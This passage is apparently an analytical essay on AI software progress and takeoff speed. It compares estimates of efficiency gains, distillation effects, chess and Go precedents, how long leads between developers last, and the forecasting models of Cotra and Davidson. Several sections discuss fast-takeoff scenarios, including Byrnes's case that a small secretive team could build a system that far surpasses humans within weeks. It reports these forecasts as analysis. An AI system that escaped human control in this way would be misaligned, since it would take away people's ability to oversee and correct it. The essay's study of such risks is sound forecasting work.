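Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives about 7,000, and multiplying the high ends gives about 9 × 10^13. Davidson and Houlden thought the upper figure was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it from 14 orders of magnitude to 10. Adding the gap between the AI system and a person gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. For a version of their model that starts with 2025 software, they added three more, for a range of 9 to 19.

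If software improves by a factor of 3 a year, twenty years of progress comes to 9.5 orders of magnitude, just above the bottom of the range of estimated ceilings, 9 to 19. A factor of 6 a year gives 15.6, and a factor of 10 gives 20, which is above the top of the range. If these ceilings are roughly right, software cannot keep improving tenfold a year for two decades, even with automated researchers.

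The ceilings also describe only what better software could achieve with a fixed amount of compute. Davidson and Houlden think there could be much less room to cut compute while holding ability constant, because such cuts soon run into hard limits. They note that nobody could train a human-level system with the compute that GPT-4 uses in a single pass. Christiano's asymmetry in chess therefore probably applies to language models too. A traveller who used all the available compute might gain ten or more orders of magnitude in effective compute, while one who wanted only to match the leader with less compute would reach the limit much sooner.

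All of this is very speculative. Davidson and Houlden say their list involves "a fair amount of guesswork", and they have no measurement for most of its entries. Much of the width of the range comes from the first entry, which applies the Chinchilla rule to the brain. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 data points in thirty years, at one a second. By that rule, it is far too large for the amount of data it receives, and Tamay Besiroglu calculated a possible saving of 4.5 orders of magnitude.

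A saving that large would imply that a network with about half a billion parameters, trained on ten billion data points, could perform as well as a brain. GPT-2 is three times that size. It seems likely that a rule derived from language models does not apply to brains, although the brain's learning algorithm may be so much better than today's that such a small network would be enough.

The figure of 10^24 FLOP is firmer, since people do learn, but it is still uncertain. It depends on a rough conversion from brain activity to arithmetic and leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. Davidson and Houlden also acknowledge that the gains they describe would be much larger than any on record. The largest example they cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2.

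### What the yearly rates count

Anson Ho tested his best guess, that software becomes 10 times more efficient each year, by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At that rate, the newer model's software should be about a million times more efficient. Ho wrote in his Epoch AI post that a million-fold difference "seems crazy", and the designs do not look different enough to account for it. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts and handles attention and word order differently, but it is still recognisably the same kind of model.

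Cunningham and colleagues give a much lower estimate. They report that the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Over the same seven years, a factor of 10 a year would have meant a ten-million-fold drop. Part of the difference may come from gains that depend on scale, which barely show up in a model as small as GPT-2. The rest depends on what else the higher estimates count as software.

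Ho thinks that most of the progress comes from better data, and credits the argument to Beren Millidge. Early developers trained their models on raw web pages. Developers now filter the text heavily, choose the mixture carefully, and add synthetic text, written by other models, for the tasks they want a model to do well. They spend billions of dollars on this work, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. Better data counts as software progress, but a thousandfold gain from it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has found a much better way for machines to learn.

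Distillation makes the accounting harder. A developer trains a large model, the teacher, and then a smaller one, the student, to imitate it. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 40 per cent fewer parameters and only 3 per cent of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the student's compute, so they record a more than thirtyfold saving. If they counted both models, the total would be 103 per cent of the teacher's compute. A developer who already has the teacher does save that compute, and can use one teacher to train many students. But a developer whose largest training run used 10^25 FLOP cannot use distillation to get a more capable model from another 10^25 FLOP.

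The same effect probably inflates differences between companies. Mertens and colleagues estimated that Microsoft and Nvidia each got about 60 times as much from their compute as small developers did, the highest figures in their study. Ho mentions Microsoft's Phi models as a good example of what synthetic data can do. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training what remained to imitate the original. Both companies used earlier, larger models to make these ones, and the study's training compute figures don't include the compute those larger models used.

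This creates the same difficulty for the time traveller as the endgame tables and neural evaluations that Christiano wanted to exclude from chess. Training data from twenty years in the future would contain the results of enormous computation on future machines. A traveller who brought only the research papers would have to regenerate that data on the computers available on arrival. Ho is not sure that data explains all of the progress, because some studies that tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data still found it to be very fast.

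A test score can also rise without much else improving, since developers may train on similar questions or the answers may end up in the training data. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought yearly factors of 16 to 26 were reasonable, or slightly high, as estimates of how fast the cost of reaching a test score falls, but that they overstated the progress in algorithms.

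Mertens and colleagues found signs of the same problem in mathematics. The shared saving was 11-fold on a test of hard mathematics questions, compared with 7.5-fold on the general test, and models from the same developer differed much more in efficiency. The researchers suspect that some developers targeted mathematics. Ho takes training to the test as a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, since models carry over some of what they learn to other work.

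Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, complicate the measurement further. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the first of them brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on science and mathematics tests. But they also use much more compute to answer each question, which a measure based on training compute leaves out, so Mertens and colleagues excluded these models.

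All the fixed-score estimates measure how quickly the compute needed for a known ability falls, which Scher calls catch-up progress. They are less informative about how software contributes to abilities that no model has had before. Mertens and colleagues examined both. Among the major developers, the least compute used by a model that reached a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP, in about two years or less. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction.

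They found nearly the reverse at the top of the rankings. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much training compute. The log-odds of a right answer rose by 2.5 between the two. Extra compute alone would have raised them by 2.9. Shared software progress and company techniques added 1.0, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3. The researchers conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier.

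That share may be too high for the period since the study ended in March 2025, just as reasoning models were becoming important. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outside estimate. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Software, in the broad sense that includes data and post-training, has probably contributed more to the newest abilities than to earlier ones.

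The falling cost of existing abilities has large consequences even if the frontier depends mainly on compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and software together cut the cost of running a fixed task by at least a factor of 4 a year. At that pace, computing work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

Software progress also reduces the compute needed to train a model, which worries people who want governments to control dangerous AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of software progress ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year, and warns that such controls would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A consumer chip that performs 10^14 operations a second can perform about 3 × 10^20 operations in a month. If software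 progress hit no limit first, that chip could train a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP in a month after about twelve years of progress at a factor of 3 a year, or after less than six years at a factor of 10.

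## Would a project with twenty years of better software leave its rivals behind?

How far ahead a project gets depends on how much compute its software saves and how fast its rivals are growing. Suppose the software saves a factor of S, every project has the same number of chips, and the rivals multiply their effective compute by g each year. They reach the project's present level after this many years:

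log(S) / log(g)

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, Christiano's 50-fold saving puts a project about 1.7 years ahead. If the rivals' physical compute grows 4.5 times a year but their software doesn't improve, the lead is about 2.6 years. A billionfold saving, which is a little less than twenty years of progress at a factor of 3 a year, gives a lead of 9 years at the tenfold rate and nearly 14 at the slower one.

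| What the rivals improve | Growth per year | Lead from a saving of 50 | Lead from 1,000 | Lead from 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, spending and software | 10 | 1.7 years | 3.0 years | 9.0 years |
| Chips and spending only | 4.5 | 2.6 years | 4.6 years | 13.8 years |
| Software only | 3 | 3.6 years | 6.3 years | 18.9 years |

The first two rows show how long the rivals take to reach the level the project starts at. By then the project will probably have bought more chips. If it buys chips as fast as its rivals do but never improves its software, they can catch up only by improving theirs, and the last row shows how long that takes. If it also improves its software as fast as they do, they never catch up.

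A small project has to use part of its saving to make up for the chips it lacks. With a tenth of the leader's compute, a 50-fold saving gives it five times the leader's effective compute, which puts it about eight months ahead at tenfold yearly growth. With a hundredth of the leader's compute, it is almost four months behind, and with a thousandth, 1.3 years behind. A billion-fold saving would put even the project with a thousandth of the leader's compute six years ahead.

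Tenfold gaps in compute are common. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But a small project may not get the whole saving from better software. If it gets only the 155-fold saving that Forethought calculated for small projects, a rival with the old software and 1,000 times the compute would stay ahead. The rival could also run more experiments and serve more users.

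In chess, a small project with twenty years of better software could have beaten the richest one. Stockfish 8 running on a 90 MHz Pentium would have been more than 200 Elo points stronger than Deep Blue.

### A large advance and a limited lead

The chess figure gives some support to the view that takeoff will be gradual, because it limits how much even an unrealistically large software advance would be worth. Christiano estimated that twenty years of hardware progress cut the cost of winning the 1995 championship by well over 1,000 times. Software cut it by a further 50 times, for a combined reduction of at least 50,000 times. Measured in orders of magnitude, software contributed at most 36 per cent of that reduction, so twenty years of software progress was worth no more than about seven years of software and hardware progress together.

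The lead is longer if the time traveller uses the whole machine. On the Pentium on which Rebel 6 was rated, Stockfish 8 would have been at least 700 points stronger. Grace found that chess programs gained about 50 points a year from hardware and software combined, so rivals would have needed about 14 years to catch up.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* applies the same kind of conversion to technology in general. It calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals 100 years or more. A fiftyfold saving in today's AI would be too small to count, a billionfold saving would be borderline, and the chess traveller's 14 years would be a moderate jump.

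Real chess programmers never made a jump that large. The largest that AI Impacts found between 1984 and 2018 was worth four years of progress. It came in 2008, and hardware explains part of it. Around the time a new version of the program Rybka took the lead, the Swedish testers replaced a 1.2 GHz computer with a 2.4 GHz one for some programs. The average program on their list gained 120 points. Two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also showed a big jump, but it was about 120 points smaller. Rybka was therefore a real advance, but worth less than four years. The data end two years before Stockfish adopted a neural network, so they can't show whether that was a jump.

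Some other technologies have jumped much further. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes AI Impacts' study of 38 trends, which found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once and clearly broke with the earlier trend. For example, the best explosives had gone from about half to about twice the power of TNT over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

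On average, large and clear jumps made up 14 per cent of the total progress in a trend, or 16 per cent on a logarithmic scale. Those shares are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. In a discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one of them explained that they began with technologies that struck them as possibly discontinuous, researched them briefly, and collected data only on the strong candidates.

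In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky and others about takeoff speeds, Christiano made a similar guess. He thought that on problems people care about, roughly 10 per cent of progress, measured in orders of magnitude, came from big jumps and the rest from fairly smooth improvement. Grace's figure of 16 per cent, which comes from a sample chosen for its jumps, is compatible with this, although Grace and Christiano may mean different things by a jump.

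Grace also found that jumps were much more common in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. Product features had 4.6 jumps per trend, counting small and doubtful ones, while the rest had 0.7. One plausible reason is that where many people are trying to improve a measure, they have already taken the easy gains. Neither of the study's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a substantial jump. In image recognition, AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

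### The case for one large discovery

Yudkowsky did not accept that smooth graphs are much evidence about general intelligence. If knowledge of algorithms determines how much hardware AGI needs, a discovery could suddenly make AGI possible on existing machines. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes the scenario Yudkowsky used to defend, in which a small team with very little compute builds a system that improves itself and goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months.

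One participant in the 2021 debate supported Yudkowsky with an analogy. Breeders have made horses at least a quarter faster since the mid-1800s, but anyone who forecast transport by extending that trend would have missed cars and aeroplanes. Christiano replied that a better approach usually starts out worse than the existing one, improves faster and eventually overtakes it. He thought many bad cars had come before the good ones.

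Another participant thought this made a fast takeoff more likely. While the new approach is still worse, few people invest in it, so it has a lot of room to improve quickly once it pulls ahead and investment shifts to it. Such events may be rare, but a few of them can matter more than all the ordinary advances. The participant argued that nobody can rule one out from graphs of economic growth without knowing something specific about the technology.

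Chess supports Christiano on this point, since the neural program Leela was weaker than traditional programs when compute was scarce. Stockfish's developers then added a neural network to Stockfish, which kept it at the top. An established project that can adopt a rival's idea doesn't have to be displaced the way the horse breeders were.

Charlie Steiner suggested that software might change the hardware AGI needs by more than 20 orders of magnitude, which is far beyond anything in chess. Even the most generous figure for Deep Blue, a factor of 360,000, is less than six orders of magnitude. A compute saving of 20 orders of magnitude would equal 20 years of growth at tenfold a year, or about 31 years at 4.5-fold a year. It can't be a saving on today's largest training runs, because it would shrink them to about a million operations.

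The suggestion makes more sense if today's methods are far too inefficient to reach general intelligence. They might need 10^44 FLOP to do what a better method could do with 10^24, which is roughly the computation in one human lifetime of learning. The formula for the lead would then be of little use. No rival could buy 10^44 FLOP in the near future, so rivals would stay behind until they found or copied the better method.

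Byrnes believes that language models have a limit of this kind. He expects that they will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, but that a different approach, closer to how the brain learns, will. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units. The whole brain's design has to fit in a rather small genome, yet people with that one design invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists, and that researchers have not yet found it despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

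Byrnes guesses that a single consumer gaming chip could train and run such a system at human level, with 1,000 times less training compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained that year, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 5,000 times less than a run of 10^26 FLOP. At tenfold yearly growth, a 5,000-fold saving amounts to only 3.7 years. Most of the lead he predicts therefore depends on his belief that language models cannot reach human level.

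He also expects the new approach to develop very quickly. Once it does anything impressive, he thinks it might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most two calendar years, to far surpass people. *AI 2027*, a scenario that reaches a similar outcome through language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes's forecast does not depend on AI systems speeding up the research, because he thinks the critical stage will already be over by the time they are good enough to do so.

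An obvious objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that technologies with great profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also points out that mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a $1 million prize, though the proof may turn out to be short.

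AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds only weak support for a large jump in the idea that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. People have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. AI Impacts would find the idea compelling if intelligence proved unusually simple for an invention and if simple inventions proved to cause jumps often. Byrnes's argument from the cortex bears on the first condition but hardly on the second. The objection is somewhat weaker now, because AI Impacts had verified only about five large jumps when it wrote this, and Grace later concluded that they were more common than she had thought.

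Byrnes also answers an objection in the style of Christiano, which is that developers could use computers' advantages over brains, such as speed, size and easy copying, to make up for a system's weaknesses early on. The system would then have no unused advantages when it reached human level. Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if something that takes a long time to fix still held the system back after it had become impressive, and he can't see what that would be.

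Chess had such an obstacle for a long time. According to *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse*, programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and they needed faster machines and many small improvements to do it. Byrnes prefers the comparison with AlphaZero, which was hard to bring up to the level of a skilled human but needed little extra work to go well beyond it. However, ordinary chess programs had already been beating the best humans for years when AlphaZero arrived. The cortex is good evidence that a better learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that the first team to build a working version would need only a few more steps.

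### How far ahead was AlphaGo?

In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. When the result became public in January, Yudkowsky wrote that it was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He took it as evidence that new algorithms can bring sudden gains even before AI systems start improving themselves. He was most alarmed that fairly simple algorithms might already be close to the foundations of human intelligence.

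Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI progress, disagreed about the size of the jump. He thought, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, that the victory came perhaps a few years ahead of schedule. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would surpass the best humans in four years, and he was off by only one year. Some experts had expected to wait another decade, but Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, had told Brundage the year before that it would take five years at most.

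The size of the jump depends on where the trend line starts. AlphaGo was about on time by Yamashita's line. Progress had slowed after 2011, so a line through the later years would make AlphaGo several years early. Other programs had also begun to improve quickly again just before the announcement. Facebook's neural network program rose two or three ranks in a few months to reach 5 dan, a strong amateur level, and an experimental version of Zen, another leading program, briefly reached the 7-dan range, also using neural networks.

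DeepMind also had far more hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. The largest version of Facebook's program used 64 graphics chips but only 8 ordinary processors, and Brundage found no other Go program that used more than about 36 processors. The smallest version of AlphaGo in DeepMind's tests, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, was rated around 2200, only slightly above Zen and another leading program, Crazy Stone. The largest was rated well over 3000. Hardware alone therefore added more than 800 points, or about 100 for each doubling of the number of graphics chips. Grace had reported the same gain for each doubling of compute in older Go programs.

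On this evidence, hardware explains most of AlphaGo's margin over earlier programs. But the comparison resembles only one of Christiano's two matches, the one on old hardware. Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's. Without that test, nobody can say how much the older programs would have gained from the extra hardware. If they would have gained little, as old chess programs do, AlphaGo's software gave it a far larger advantage on the large cluster than on a single machine.

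DeepMind's team of 15 to 20 people was also much larger than other Go teams, such as Facebook's, which had one or two researchers. In a later discussion of takeoff, one participant argued that the jump in Go came from a jump in investment, and that such a jump was less likely for economically useful systems because many companies would already be spending heavily on them. Another replied that few groups were explicitly trying to build AGI and that DeepMind was by far the best funded, so the same thing could happen again.

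That reply has become less convincing as competition has grown. In September 2026 Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on its index of AI capabilities and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Claude was ahead on tests of software engineering.

Yudkowsky saw a further lesson in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, which learned without any human games and played better than the original. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that accumulated human knowledge would keep any one project from pulling far ahead, and in Go that knowledge turned out to be unnecessary. This is a fair point about games, where a program can create its own practice by playing against itself, but it is less clear that a project could replace human knowledge so easily in areas without fixed rules and a clear winner.

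### How long does a lead last?

In 2026, competitors have usually caught up within months. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best downloadable models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from January to late May. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index. For example, Kimi K2.6, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that score.

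Closing the gap may take longer than four months. The gap is about the size of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other. The lag also varies by task. On a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly to measure visual reasoning, the downloadable models were about seven months behind.

These competitors caught up with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about one-eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error.

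At tenfold yearly growth, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good software would be a year behind. A four-month lag corresponds to a factor of only about 2.2. So if the developers of downloadable models do have a tenfold disadvantage, they make up nearly a factor of 5 in other ways, at least as the index measures it. This is close to Anson Ho's guess in Epoch AI's newsletter that training on a leading model's outputs shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

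Ho doubts that developers with little compute can catch up by inventing better algorithms. The leaders have more compute for experiments, can pay more for talented researchers, and gain more from improvements that depend on scale. They can also copy their poorer rivals' ideas. Training on a leader's outputs, by contrast, mainly helps developers who are behind, and it doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to pass on the abilities of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and Ho thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

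The method works less well for small models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a difficult science test. A model with 32 billion parameters that learned from it scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. Models trained this way may do better on popular tests than in general use, so index scores could make a follower seem closer to the leader than it is.

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports two developments that seem to conflict. In May, Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. Both can be true if rivals take longer to match the hardest and most dangerous abilities than to match test scores.

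A lead can also be longer than average just after a breakthrough. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, one leading laboratory jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. A project with twenty years of new software would be at the start of such a cycle, with a far larger jump than any on record.

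### What secrecy changes

Rivals who could copy the time traveller's results would not have to repeat the twenty years of research. If the traveller published everything, even a billionfold advantage in software would last only as long as it took others to understand the new methods and train a model with them. Ho gives three months as an example of how long the training alone might take. Rivals who had to work out the methods from limited public information would need longer, as the academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 did. If the traveller kept everything secret, the lead would be the 9 to 14 years in the table above, unless rivals made the same discoveries sooner.

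Even if a project keeps its methods secret, rivals who see what its system can do learn that the result is possible, and they may put much more effort into getting it themselves. In 1986 physicists found a superconductor, a material that conducts electricity without resistance, in a class of ceramics where nobody had expected one. It worked at about 30 degrees above absolute zero, close to the existing trend. Within a year a related material had passed 90 degrees, and by 1988 the record was around 125. Grace noticed that sharp changes like this in the rate of progress often came with jumps. Of 15 trends with such changes, 14 had a jump at the same time as at least one of them. The project that makes a breakthrough may therefore not be the one that gains most from it.

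A developer can prevent rivals from training on its best model's outputs by keeping the model to itself or offering it only to selected customers. Most developers could not do this for long without giving up revenue they need for more chips. Byrnes expects his cheaper approach would remove this pressure, because a team that needs few chips needs few investors. He thinks the team might not release any product until it had a system far beyond human ability.

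But a simple discovery is also easy to leak. An employee would struggle to remember twenty years of chess improvements, but might be able to pass on the key idea behind a new learning algorithm in a short description. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a system with such an algorithm once it was known and developed. A billionfold efficiency gain might therefore give a project a shorter lead than a fiftyfold gain, if the method behind it is much easier to pass on.

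If the algorithm stayed secret, a project far ahead of everyone else could use up its lead on testing and safety work. Byrnes thinks this is the only way to slow such a takeoff deliberately, and that it would realistically gain months at best. Even a short lead could matter, because he does not rule out that a single training run could go from a system that seems irrelevant to one far beyond human ability, and he expects such runs to take perhaps a couple of weeks. A rival four months behind would then still be training weaker systems when the leader finished.

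## How do software gains change the date of transformative AI and the length of the takeoff?

A software gain can bring transformative AI sooner without making the takeoff any faster. The date depends on how long effective compute takes to reach the level that such AI requires:

years to a threshold = log(required effective compute / current effective compute) / log(yearly compute growth × yearly software growth)

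Suppose transformative AI needs 2,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run, and physical compute grows 4 times a year. With no software progress, the wait is 5.5 years. If software improves by a factor of 3 a year, effective compute grows twelvefold each year and the wait falls to about 3.1 years. If software improves by a factor of 10 a year, the wait is about 2.1 years.

The length of a takeoff is the time between two thresholds. In the next example, AI reaches substantial but partial ability at 2,000 times today's effective compute, and can do all cognitive work at 10,000 times that level. Compute grows 4-fold a year and software 3-fold, except in the last row.

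| What happens to software | Years until takeoff starts | Length of takeoff in years | Years until it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sudden gain | 3.1 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| A 50-fold gain today | 1.5 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| A 50-fold gain on the day takeoff starts | 3.1 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| Growth of 10 times a year instead of 3 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

Both 50-fold gains bring full automation forward by 1.6 years, to the same day. The early gain doesn't change the length of the takeoff, because it moves the start and the end forward equally. The late gain shortens the takeoff by more than 40 per cent. A permanently higher rate of software progress makes the takeoff start sooner and also shortens it.

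### The software rate in Cotra's report

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy applied this kind of calculation to the whole gap in training compute between GPT-3, which took about 10^23 FLOP, and transformative AI. She estimated the compute required from several comparisons with biology, such as the computation in a human brain, and weighted each one. In his retrospective on the report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander describes the gap as twelve orders of magnitude.

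Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on software than on any other main part of her model. She started from Hernandez and Brown's halving times of 16 months for image recognition and 13 months for mixed-integer programming. Christiano told her that Grace's older survey suggested between 13 and 36 months. Cotra chose a slower rate than most of these numbers implied because researchers could work directly on those narrow problems, while nobody had yet trained a transformative model. She reasoned that the compute needed to train one could therefore fall only as a by-product of other work. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control.

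Cotra assumed software progress of about 30 per cent a year. Epoch AI later estimated 200 per cent a year for language models, or a factor of 3. Alexander reports that Cotra expected effective compute, which combines software progress with growth in computing power, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and that it grew by a factor of 10.7.

If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it takes almost 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, which would put transformative AI in about 2042. Cotra's median was roughly a decade later because she did not expect compute to keep growing that fast. At 10.7-fold a year, the same growth takes less than 12 years, which moves the date to about 2032. Correcting only the software rate shortens the 22 years to 13, so software accounts for most of the difference.

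Errors in the biological comparisons, which critics had mostly attacked, matter much less. A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only 1.8 years at Cotra's growth rate. Alexander notes that using only the most plausible comparison, a human brain that plans over hours or days, barely changes her result.

A few critics did single out software, including Yudkowsky, who complained that the halving time was too slow. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly criticised the report's reliance on Moore's law, but also remarked that the software forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that software would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought she was too confident because she used a single halving time instead of a range that could change over the years. She does seem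 to have been too confident, since her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance of dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022.

Alexander attributes the error to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, while there were still many improvements to find at the frontier. Erdil and Besiroglu's results on image recognition fit this explanation, because the compute needed for high accuracy fell much faster than the compute needed for modest accuracy. But Cotra's reason for caution still applies, because the factor of 3 measures how fast the compute needed to predict text falls, and nobody can yet check whether the compute needed to train transformative AI falls at the same rate.

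### Davidson's gap

A later report for the same foundation, Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year. There must also be enough chips to run the AI in place of the people who now do the work. Davidson estimates that automating the first 20 per cent could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

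His best guess was that full automation would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 software, and that 20 per cent automation would take 10^32. The gap is four orders of magnitude, though he considered anything from one to eight plausible.

The evidence for the size of the gap is weak, as Davidson admits. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. If going from partial to full automation takes two more improvements of that size, the gap is a factor of 90,000. A comparison with human brains gives a much smaller estimate. A brain that is 10 per cent bigger goes with about 5 more IQ points, so a tenfold bigger brain would add about 120 points if the relationship held that far. A model ten times bigger needs roughly 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be about a factor of 100.

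Because jobs consist of connected tasks, an AI that can take over a fifth of the work without much reorganisation may already be close to taking over all of it. But AI might learn the first 20 per cent of tasks from exercises that last seconds and the rest only from exercises that last a month, in which case the gap between automating 20 per cent of tasks and automating all of them would exceed five orders of magnitude.

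To calculate how fast developers cross the gap, Davidson multiplies three quantities:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

He first considered human investment alone. Spending can rise quickly at first, because developers can use a larger share of the world's AI chips for one training run. He guessed that this share would triple each year until it reached a limit. Effective compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year before the limit and about 0.4 after it. If the rising share covers one of the four orders of magnitude, crossing the gap takes about eight years.

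Software supplies only about 0.14 of the 0.4 orders of magnitude of yearly growth in this calculation. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research had brought 1.25 doublings of efficiency. He expected that spending to grow 25 per cent a year, so efficiency would double every 2.2 years. If software improved by a factor of 3 a year instead, total growth would be about 0.74 orders of magnitude a year. The three orders of magnitude that the rising share doesn't cover would then take about 4 years instead of almost 8.

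He then added the help that AI gives to research before it can do everything. If AI takes over half of the tasks in a project, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the output. AI can also do much more of its own half than people did. The extra work is useful only to the extent that it can make up for a shortage of human work on the remaining tasks. When AI automates a share x of the tasks, output rises by a factor between

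1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)^3

The exponent of 3 comes from Davidson's best guess about how much the tasks still done by humans slow down the rest. Automating 20 per cent of tasks multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, automating half by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters by between 4 and 64. These are the immediate gains in the pace of research, and they shrink later as improvements become harder to find.

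Modelling human investment more carefully lengthened the takeoff from eight years to twelve, and adding partial automation then shortened it to about five. To allow for his uncertainty, Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a tenth of takeoffs shorter than 0.8 years and a tenth longer than 12.5. His personal estimate, which also allowed for practical delays and sudden jumps, had a median of 3 years and a wider spread, with a 10th percentile of 0.3 years and a 90th percentile of 20.

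The median date for full automation in Davidson's model was 2043, compared with 2053 in Cotra's model with the same range of compute requirements. Most of the difference came from partly capable AI speeding up later progress in Davidson's model. Davidson also expected spending on the largest training run to keep doubling about every three years, while Cotra had assumed it would grow only 3 per cent a year after reaching about $200 billion.

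The report's assumption about the rate of software progress was soon out of date. Davidson had followed Cotra in assuming that software efficiency had been doubling every 2.5 years, or about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. He noted that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer and speed up the takeoff. In a talk at Anthropic three months after the report came out, he cited an Epoch AI estimate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. He guessed that software in the broad sense, including data and post-training, had produced about half of all AI progress in the previous five years.

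In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into the model, which moved the date to 2030, according to Alexander. When Davidson kept his original growth rates but lowered his median compute requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved to 2034 and the takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

### The time traveller at the gap

Suppose Christiano's time traveller arrives just as AI can automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks. A 50-fold saving is 1.7 orders of magnitude, about 42 per cent of a four-order gap. At Davidson's average speed of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year without automation, the takeoff would shrink from eight years to 4.6. A billionfold saving is nine orders of magnitude, enough to cross the widest gap Davidson considered plausible.

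The chess figure of 50 is probably too low to use here. A project crossing the gap would aim for the greatest ability it can get from its chips, and when the same chess software was used that way, it was worth a factor of at least 1,000, or three quarters of the gap.

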